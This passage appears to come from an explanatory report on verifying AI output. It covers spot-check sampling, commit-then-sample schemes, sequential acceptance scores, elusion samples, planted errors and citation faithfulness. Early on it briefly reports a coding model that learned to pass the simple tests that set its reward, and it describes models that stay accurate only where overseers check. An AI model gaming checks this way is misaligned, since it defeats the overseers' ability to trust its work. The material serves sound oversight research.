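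Some errors show up only when two passages are compared. A contract may specify delivery in 30 days on page 12 and in 60 days on page 340. Each page looks fine alone, and a random sample of a tenth of the pages includes both about 1% of the time.

Random sampling also stops working if the model can tell which parts the overseer will check. If the manager always watches the first five minutes of every hour, a model can earn approval by taking care to be accurate only about those minutes. The coding model that Wen and colleagues trained did something similar when it learned to pass the simple tests that decided its reward.

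One remedy is to have the model commit to its work before anyone chooses the sample. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companies that pay a cloud provider to train a model further on their data but cannot inspect the model themselves. During training, the provider stores intermediate results and sends the client a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if someone altered the record. The client waits until afterwards to reveal which blocks of the computation it wants to check, and a protected area of the provider's hardware then recomputes them. Because the provider doesn't know in advance which blocks will be checked, it cannot do those properly and fake the rest.

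The manager could ask the model for the smallest distance between a forklift and a person in each of the 600 minutes, and draw the sample only after receiving the list. Any wrong distance would then count as an error, even in a minute when nobody was in danger. If the model misjudges distances in 5% of the minutes, checking 56 minutes will probably expose an error, even if only one of the mistakes hid a close pass. The list doesn't help if the model's only mistake is in the minute with the close pass.

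### How many passed checks are enough

The organiser in the earlier example, who tests randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule, has a similar problem. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each test has a one-in-a-hundred chance of selecting it, and the organiser can also make mistakes when checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate how many tests the schedule must pass before the organiser can accept it, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering its questions. The verifier is normally an algorithm that carries out every check correctly, but here it is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

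Two numbers describe each check. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly, and c the lowest probability that the person does it properly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. If any check fails, the organiser immediately rejects the schedule. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score must reach 20.

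This works because, if the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so on average the score does not grow. The organiser is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or losing games, and who therefore has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This limit holds no matter how the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. But q and c must hold for every possible answer, including a truthful one laid out so that the person is likely to misread it.

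For the schedule, q is 0.99. If the organiser does nine checks in ten properly (c = 0.9), q̄ is 0.991, and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. That is more than three times the number of requirements, because random draws often repeat requirements the organiser has already tested. Going through the list once would be quicker, and an organiser who made no mistakes would then know whether the schedule meets every requirement. With c = 0.9, the organiser would catch a single conflict about 90% of the time.

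Every extra check also gives a correct schedule another chance to fail, because the model has to supply a usable answer and the organiser has to read it correctly. If the model always does its part and the organiser reads each answer correctly with probability c, a correct schedule is guaranteed only a c^n chance of passing n checks. With c = 0.9, that is 35% after ten checks and practically zero after 332. To keep that chance at 80% over about 300 checks, the organiser could misread only one answer in roughly 1,300.

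These are worst-case figures, since not every mistake makes a good schedule fail. In practice an organiser would also look again at a failed check before rejecting the whole schedule. This prevents some correct schedules from being rejected, but the organiser may also wrongly dismiss a real conflict.

A review therefore needs enough checks to catch false claims but few enough to let true ones through, and sometimes no number does both. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give an example where some numbers work. Each check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per check as they tire. Two checks are enough to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 10%. With more than eleven, the chance of accepting a true claim is no longer guaranteed to be at least 80%.

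The schedule needs many checks because each one covers only a small part of it. Some problems have checks that involve the whole input at once. To verify a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random string of zeros and ones and compare the results, which is much less work than redoing the entire multiplication. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time.

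When people check the product of 20-by-20 matrices by redoing the multiplication, slips in the long calculation let a wrong product through up to 6.2% of the time. Five random comparisons take the same total effort and lower that limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed rate of accepting a correct product from 93.8% to 91.1%. The researchers assumed these levels of human reliability and did not measure them. The method also relies on algebra that spreads one wrong number across many results, but a close pass in a video affects only the few seconds in which it happens.

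Reviewers can follow up on suspicious answers instead of drawing every check at random, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. If the organiser picks a requirement at random with probability one in five and otherwise follows a hunch, the score takes 1,663 passed checks to reach 20. Hunches may well find conflicts sooner, but passing a check chosen on a hunch cannot raise the score any further without a known chance that the hunch would expose a false claim.

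Nobody has tested this procedure on people. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it, but the questioner used neither random draws nor a score. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, accepted 6% of the wrong answers to difficult science questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to defend. The rate was 9% when Sonnet was also told that the questioner was a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance.

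When Haiku cross-examined Sonnet, which was defending its own answers to the harder questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones without a revision. For that pair of models, such acceptance was no sign that an answer was correct. It was a useful sign when Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same questions, because Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones without a revision.

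### Checking where errors are most likely

Suppose the manager now wants to find every close pass and talk to the drivers involved. The model ranks the 600 minutes by how close a forklift seemed to come to a person, and the manager watches the top 60 and finds five close passes. Sixty random minutes would have contained only a tenth of the close passes on average, so even a mediocre ranking can save a lot of time. But the manager still doesn't know how many close passes are in the other 540 minutes.

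Lawyers have the same problem when they must hand over every relevant document in a case. A search picks out likely documents and people read those, but nobody reads what the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading only the selected documents can never show how many relevant ones the search left out. Two archives could have identical selected documents even if everything left out was irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. Someone who read only the selected documents couldn't tell the two archives apart.

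The check therefore has to include a random sample of what the search excluded, which lawyers call an *elusion sample*. Suppose the manager watches 60 random minutes from the remaining 540 and sees no close pass. At 95% confidence, up to 24 of the 540 could still contain one. The manager has already found five such minutes, so the ranking may have caught as few as 5 of 29, or 17%. To show that it caught at least half, the manager would need to watch 212 random minutes and see no close pass in any of them.

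To rule out m or more missed items among N₀ excluded ones, an auditor has to inspect a number of them proportional to N₀/m, even if the auditor can choose each item based on what earlier inspections found. Simple random sampling comes within a constant factor of the minimum, so a cleverer way of choosing items would not reduce the number of inspections by much.

A miss rate that looks small can also be misleading when relevant items are rare. If 1% of an archive is relevant and an audit shows that missed documents make up no more than 0.5% of the archive, the search may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

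The auditor must also settle on the search before looking at the elusion sample. If the lawyers use the sample to improve the search, they need a new sample to test it. The same applies to AI systems that retrieve a few passages from a large collection and answer from those. Reading the retrieved passages can show whether they support the answer, but only a sample of the rest can show how often the system overlooks something important.

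A model's stated confidence can also help people choose which answers to check. Checking only the answers the model is unsure about would miss its confident mistakes. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the answers into groups, called strata, based here on confidence, and checking a random sample from each. The overall estimate weights each group by its size. Map-makers use the same method to correct areas measured from satellite images. Stratified sampling gives sound estimates even if the model's confidence is badly off, and more precise ones if the groups differ in accuracy.

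Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested spot-checking on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it got 80.5% right. They had the full answer key but used only 200 correct-or-incorrect labels for each estimate, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points when they gave each confidence group a share of the labels proportional to its size, and by 4.56 points when they gave every group the same number. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so equal shares wasted many labels on small groups that hardly affected the overall estimate.

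Comparing 2.46 with 4.56 shows how to divide the labels among the groups, but measuring the benefit of using confidence at all requires comparing both with a simple random sample. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 answers would be off by about 2.8 points. Stratifying in proportion to size made 200 labels about as useful as 250 random ones. With equal shares, 200 labels were only about as useful as 75 random ones, so an auditor would have done better to ignore confidence.

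Estimating an error rate is also a different task from finding the errors. Someone who wants to correct as many wrong answers as possible should check the groups where errors are most common, though the errors found there won't represent the whole.

### Reading by risk in breast screening

A large Swedish trial tested giving riskier cases more attention in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, a system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported procedure cut the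 radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers than the standard one.

To learn what screening had missed, the researchers waited and counted *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In the final results, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cases) and 1.76 with standard reading (93 cases).

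The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial met its goal of showing that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse. It did not establish that the procedure reduces interval cancers, since the difference could easily be chance. The evidence was clearer that screening itself found a larger share of the cancers with the AI procedure, 80.5% against 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a normal result.

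The trial is strong evidence that people can safely spend less time on low-risk cases, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody read those cases, because at least one radiologist still read each examination. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images, because radiologists in the AI group had both.

Risk scores can miss cases, and more data may not fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the trial's version of the AI system with a newer one on past Norwegian screening examinations. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave 87.1% the top score and the newer one 93.5%. Of the interval cancers, which screening had missed, both versions gave only about 45% the top score, so more than half would still have gone to a single reader. Some interval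 cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, and extra reading would not have caught those.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

The sample sizes above depend on the reviewer's detection rate, which the manager cannot learn from approved reports. The manager can estimate it by planting known errors among the real material and counting how many the reviewer finds. Suppose the manager plants 40 errors in a batch of AI reports and the reviewer catches 28, a detection rate of 70%. If the reviewer also finds 14 genuine errors, the batch probably contained about 14/0.7 = 20, and the reviewer missed about six. But with only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%.

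The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones. If the reviewer found only half of the genuine errors, the batch contained 28, and the reviewer missed 14 instead of six.

Airports have used planted targets for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags.

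Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item in the covert tests. Yet screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the planted images, some of which look artificial. The detection rate for planted images was thus useful for telling better screeners from worse ones, but it overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. A company that plants errors in AI reports should expect the same, unless it takes them from real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed.

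A reasonably reliable comparison of screeners required about 100 planted images per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend more if the result affects somebody's job. The number required rose to 189 by the end of the four years, because nearly all the screeners were scoring highly and differed less. They may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which might not have been enough to prevent that.

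These numbers are hard to reach outside an airport. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags, so a screener saw 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. Someone who reviews five AI reports a day would need more than two and a half years to see that many at the same rate. A small team would have to plant errors more often or combine results from several reviewers. But errors are easier to notice when they are common, so planting many would make the measured detection rate higher than the rate in ordinary work. The company also has to keep a list of what it planted and remove whatever the reviewer missed, or those errors will stay in its reports.

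The airport data included no usable count of false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect hit rate on the planted images. A company testing its reviewers should therefore also count how many correct claims they reject.

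## Citations and quotations: how they are produced and how they fail

A citation lets a reviewer check a claim by reading the passage that supposedly proves it, rather than sampling the input at random. If a model has read a 400-page supply contract and reports that the buyer can leave with 60 days' notice, a pointer to clause 14.2 can reduce the check from days of reading to a minute. What the reviewer learns from the check depends partly on how the system produced the citation.

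### Three ways to attach a source

Many systems retrieve passages before they write, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with a benchmark called ALCE. A search program ranks 100-word passages by how well they match a question. The language model typically gets the top five, numbered, and must answer from them, citing the supporting passages by number in each sentence. The model can cite only what the search found, and on one set of factual questions, the top five passages contained 56.8% of the answers.

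A system can also write first and search for support afterwards. In ALCE's version, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, these answers contained 18.6% of the key points of a reference answer, compared with 12.0% for answers written from passages. But the citations fully supported only 15.5% of the sentences, compared with 51.1% when the model wrote from passages. Many sentences written from memory were correct but had no similar passage in the collection.

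Adding citations after an answer is written does less harm if the model that wrote the answer had the source passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a small model trained to add citations to finished answers. On answers that Llama 3.1 70B had written from ALCE's passages, the small model's citations fully supported 54.8% of the sentences, compared with 61.4% for Llama's own citations. However, 65.9% of the small model's citations were relevant, compared with 58.1% of Llama's.

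The third method is to train a model to quote. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) did this with GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They prompted an earlier model to give answers followed by a page title and a quotation, and people rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers trained GopherCite on the good examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also used the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers.

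After the initial training, GopherCite copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The researchers then restricted its output so that any text inside a quotation had to match the retrieved page exactly, which made invented quotations impossible.

### What an exact match proves

If a system lacks such a restriction, a program can search the document for each quotation afterwards with almost no effort. Ahuja (2026) did this in *The Checking Problem* for four models working on real investment-fund filings. When the models summarised a filing, 93.1% of the passages they cited appeared in it, and when they compared several filings, 91.9% did.

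A quotation can fail to match its source even when the model didn't invent anything. When Ahuja first searched a converted copy of each filing, the conversion caused 20% of the apparent failures. A matching program can usually ignore spaces and line breaks safely, but it can't ignore small words, since dropping "not" turns "may not" into "may".

A successful match between a quotation and its source document proves only that the words appear there. A short phrase may appear in many places with different meanings. The quotation may also leave out a qualification that follows it, such as a clause beginning with "unless", or come from an argument that the author later rejects.

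### Five tests for one citation

Suppose the model's claim about the supply contract is "The buyer can end the contract at any time with 60 days' notice." The model cites clause 14.2 on page 112 and quotes it: "The Buyer may terminate this Agreement at any time on sixty days' written notice." The contract is two years old.

The source has to exist. The overseer opens the company's files, finds the contract, and confirms it is the signed version, not an earlier draft.

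The passage has to *be in the source*. A text search finds the quotation on page 112, word for word.

The passage also has to *support the claim*, meaning that, read in context, it makes the claim true or likely. Somebody has to read the clause to judge this. Clause 14.2 supports the claim because it gives the right to the buyer. If it gave the right to the supplier instead, the quotation could still be exact, but it would not support the claim.

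The model must not have *left out contrary passages*. Clause 31.7, on page 287, reads, "Clause 14.2 shall not apply during the first five years." The buyer therefore cannot use the 60-day notice for another three years, and the claim is false, even though the citation has passed every test so far. This is *cherry-picked evidence*, genuine evidence that is convincing only because contrary evidence is missing. It can happen without intent to mislead. For example, a search for "terminate" and "notice" would find clause 14.2 but not clause 31.7, which contains neither word.

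Looking for contrary passages can take far more work than the earlier tests, because the overseer must check that nothing else in 400 pages limits clause 14.2. A search for "14.2" would find clause 31.7, but it would miss a sentence such as "Neither party may withdraw before 2030." Menick and colleagues suggest using an opposing model to look for omitted passages.

Finally, the model has to have *relied on the passage*. It might have written "60 days" because many contracts have that notice period, then found a clause that fitted, and the output would look the same. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that if a model relies on a passage, changing the relevant information in it should change the model's answer or the evidence it uses. The overseer could change "sixty" to "ninety" in a copy of the contract and ask again. If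 the model still answers "60 days" and cites clause 14.2, it is probably not getting the number from the clause.

Claims that something is absent, and claims about a whole collection, usually have no single passage to which these tests can be applied. Menick and colleagues give as examples "No US President was ever an AI researcher" and the claim that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

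### Citation precision and recall

Gao and colleagues score a whole answer with two measures. One is *citation recall*, the share of sentences in the answer that their citations fully support. A sentence counts if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together establish it.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that are precise. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support its sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support the sentence without it. A citation is precise if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has full support.

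Here is a four-sentence answer about the supply contract, with the cited passages labelled A to E.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Fully supported | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer can leave with 60 days' notice. | A (clause 14.2) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Notice must be in writing and go to the supplier's head office. | A (written notice), B (the address for notices) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The buyer must pay for goods already ordered. | C (the duty to pay), D (insurance) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
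| The supplier must return the deposit within 30 days. | E (return of the deposit, with no deadline) | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are precise, so precision is 67%. Neither A nor B fully supports the second sentence alone, but both count as precise because removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported. If the system dropped its citation from the last sentence, precision would rise to 80% and recall would stay the same.

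Both measures compare the answer only with the passages it cites, so clause 31.7 does not affect either score, and a cherry-picked answer can score 100% on both. An answer that just copies the top search result and cites it also scores almost perfectly, which is why ALCE measures fluency and correctness as well.

ALCE scores citations with a language model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. The model's judgements matched people's 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. The model can't detect partial support, so it tends to score precision lower than people do.

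### Early results

People judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the rates for the rest were 90% and 80%.

Menick and colleagues warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Their model, GopherCite, answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted an article containing the company's slogan. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, people rated 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The gap would be smaller for ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's are designed to invite false answers. Still, raters who see only a quotation may accept a joke or a line from a novel as evidence, and training then rewards such answers.

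Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations of four commercial products in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

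### Recent error rates

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, got 7,583 summaries, and broke these into 98,020 claims. A language model then compared each claim with the pages the summary cited and classified 11.0% as unsupported. Of all the claims, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

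The true share of unsupported claims could be lower, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, which some summaries cited. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some summaries also gave live weather figures that had changed by the time the researchers fetched the page. However, the comparison was lenient in one respect. It counted a claim as supported if any page the summary cited backed it, even though a reader might have to open eight pages to find the right one.

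In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison and got a much worse result. They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and compared each statement in the summaries with the pages cited for it. They estimate that only 56.7% of cited statements were supported. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

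Xu and colleagues had found that 94.8% of health claims were supported. The two studies matched claims to pages differently, and they also used different questions. Agnoli and colleagues took long, realistic questions from a medical benchmark, while Xu and colleagues used whatever people were searching for that day. Agnoli and colleagues also relied on a small checking model that often missed support, although they corrected their estimate for this. An error rate for a product's citations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the rule for counting a claim as supported.

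Agnoli and colleagues also had a model grade the summaries against criteria written by physicians. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate. An overseer cannot judge whether medical advice is right from its citations alone, because a cited page can support bad advice or leave out an important warning.

Other tests check whether a citation leads to the right source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article within the first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer,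 and paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that ten systems from 2025 invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Internet Archive had no record of it, so the count may include real pages that the archive never saved.

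Two research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The higher average came mostly from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

Dead links are the easiest citation error to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each link and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or charged for access.

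A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and then fetched the pages the reports cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts attributed to it in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

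More searching made the models' cited claims less likely to be supported. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, its sources supported 79% of its cited claims. With a limit of 150 calls, they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a quick look at the sources would not have revealed the decline. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had retrieved.

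These figures probably overstate how often the models misused a source. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it may not have been meant to cover. Another language model did the judging and counted doubtful cases as failures.

In systems of several agents, a claim can also change as it passes from one to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in three open research systems to the agents that made them. In the two systems with stronger models, the coordinating agent failed mainly by attaching the wrong citations, and the agents below it failed mainly by making things up. In the system with a smaller model, agents made things up at every stage. A developer who can see only the final report would not know which agent to fix.

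### Citations fitted to an answer afterwards

These error rates don't measure whether the model used the passages it cited. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if the passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. A model that answers from memory and then picks a passage to match has *post-rationalised* its citation. Systems that write an answer first and then search for sources do this by design. Systems that retrieve passages first can do it too, because the model may be able to answer without them.

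Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a model built for answering with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added phrase gave the passage no new facts, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored it.

When the phrase was in a search-result passage that the model had treated as relevant but not cited, the model now cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for a passage it had already cited for something else and 12% for a random passage. These rates cover only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

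Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted every case. They added four words from the model's answer to a passage it had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set of web questions. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

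The researchers also checked how often the model cited the passage without the added words. This control was essential for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. With the added words, the model cited these passages somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without them, it cited the passages every time, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited, so the high rate was not evidence of a large effect. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

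Khan and Bhuyan also tested three research agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. Rewarding correct answers therefore did not make citations noticeably more faithful, at least in models of this size.

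The experiments show most directly that the choice of citation can depend on superficial similarity, so the citation alone is weak evidence of where the answer came from. A citation that moves does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then chosen the citation by matching words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation. Much depended on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation.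 The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important.

This suggests that partly separate processes determine what the model answers and whether it cites. The finding comes from simple questions with one-fact answers and a single document, and larger models may work differently.

An overseer checking one claim can often ignore how the model produced the citation. If clause 14.2 exists and supports the claim, and nothing else in the contract contradicts it, the claim is true, even if the model guessed "60 days" before finding the clause. It is also acceptable for a lawyer to remember a rule and look up the reference afterwards.

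Faithfulness matters more when the overseer wants to predict how the model will do on claims nobody checks. Suppose 95 of 100 supply contracts have a notice period of 60 days. A model that always answers "60 days" and then cites the notice clause will be right 95 times, with a supporting citation each time. A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen answers has a 32% chance of finding no errors. Even a reviewer who checks all 100 will correctly measure 95% accuracy on these contracts.

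If the next 100 contracts come from a country where 90 days is normal, the same model will get most of them wrong. A model that had read the clauses would do about as well as before. A reviewer could not tell the two models apart from good citations on the first batch, but could do so by changing "sixty" to "ninety" in a few of the contracts and asking again. Anyone who opened the citations in the second batch would easily spot the errors, since each would lead to a clause with a 90-day period. A reviewer who had stopped checking because the first batch looked so good would miss them.

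Adding a citation after the answer is written may also make cherry-picking more likely. A program that searches for the closest match to the finished sentence "The buyer can end the contract at any time" will return clause 14.2 and miss the exception in clause 31.7, which is worded very differently. A model that reads the contract before answering could find clause 31.7 and change its answer. But it can also miss the exception and rely entirely on clause 14.2, and then its claim is false even though the citation is faithful to what it relied on.

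## What people do with the evidence they are shown

A citation to clause 14.2 protects the company only if someone opens the contract, reads the clause and rejects the claim if the clause doesn't support it. People can fail at each step, so Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but far fewer measured scepticism or verification, so when people accept fewer wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they checked more or just trusted the AI less.

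### How often people open the sources

In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers record their web browsing. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to a page with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. The method may have missed some clicks, since the researchers matched only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries weeks after the searches. Many everyday searches have little at stake, so a lawyer checking a contract may well behave differently.

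People in experiments open sources more often, but still not often. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments by Kim and colleagues. Participants opened a source 22–28% of the time in one experiment and about 7% of the time in the other, which used health questions.

Warren and colleagues got a very different result. They asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, and 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. The documents were on the same page as the verdict, and reviewing claims was the participants' only task for half an hour. When the system gave no explanation, people opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for two kinds of written explanation. The explanations seem to have convinced some people that they didn't need to open every document.

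Citations may affect people who never open them. In the first of Kim and colleagues' experiments, listing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more confident in their own answers. Few participants clicked on the sources, so Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' names caused much of the effect. But Kim and colleagues had picked sources that contained correct information, which commercial products often don't do. The experiment therefore can't show how people react to a citation that looks respectable but doesn't support the claim.

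Some evidence suggests that such citations can mislead people. In several of the studies below, people accepted a wrong answer and said they did so because it included quotations or evidence. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign of credibility without knowing where the numbers came from.

### The full text, three passages or an explanation

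Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once people open the evidence. Their 162 participants, recruited online in the United States, checked information that an AI system had extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. For each article, the system filled in five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had prompted the model to give plausible but incorrect ones, such as drones with thermal cameras when the article described camera traps.

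Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. One group of 54 had the whole article as a PDF. Another had three paragraphs that a standard search program picked because their words best matched the answer. The last group had an explanation written by a language model and could not see the article.

| Evidence | Seconds per judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Right answers rejected (calculated) |
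|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The accuracy figures are close enough that the differences could be chance (p = 0.08). The last two columns are a calculation from the published averages. Let f be the share of wrong answers that people accepted and r the share of right answers that they rejected. With 30% of answers wrong,

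accuracy = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3(1 − f)

acceptance = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3f

Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives

f = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

People who read the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, three times the share accepted by people who read passages. Their overall accuracy hardly suffered, because they also accepted nearly all the right answers. Irons and colleagues directly confirm the main result, that the explanation group was significantly worse than both other groups at judging the wrong answers.

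Accuracy would be even more misleading with a better model. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, accuracy would be 89% with the article, 84% with passages and 92% with the explanation. Accepting every answer unread would give 90%. The explanation would look like the best tool, although people using it would still accept 60% of the wrong answers.

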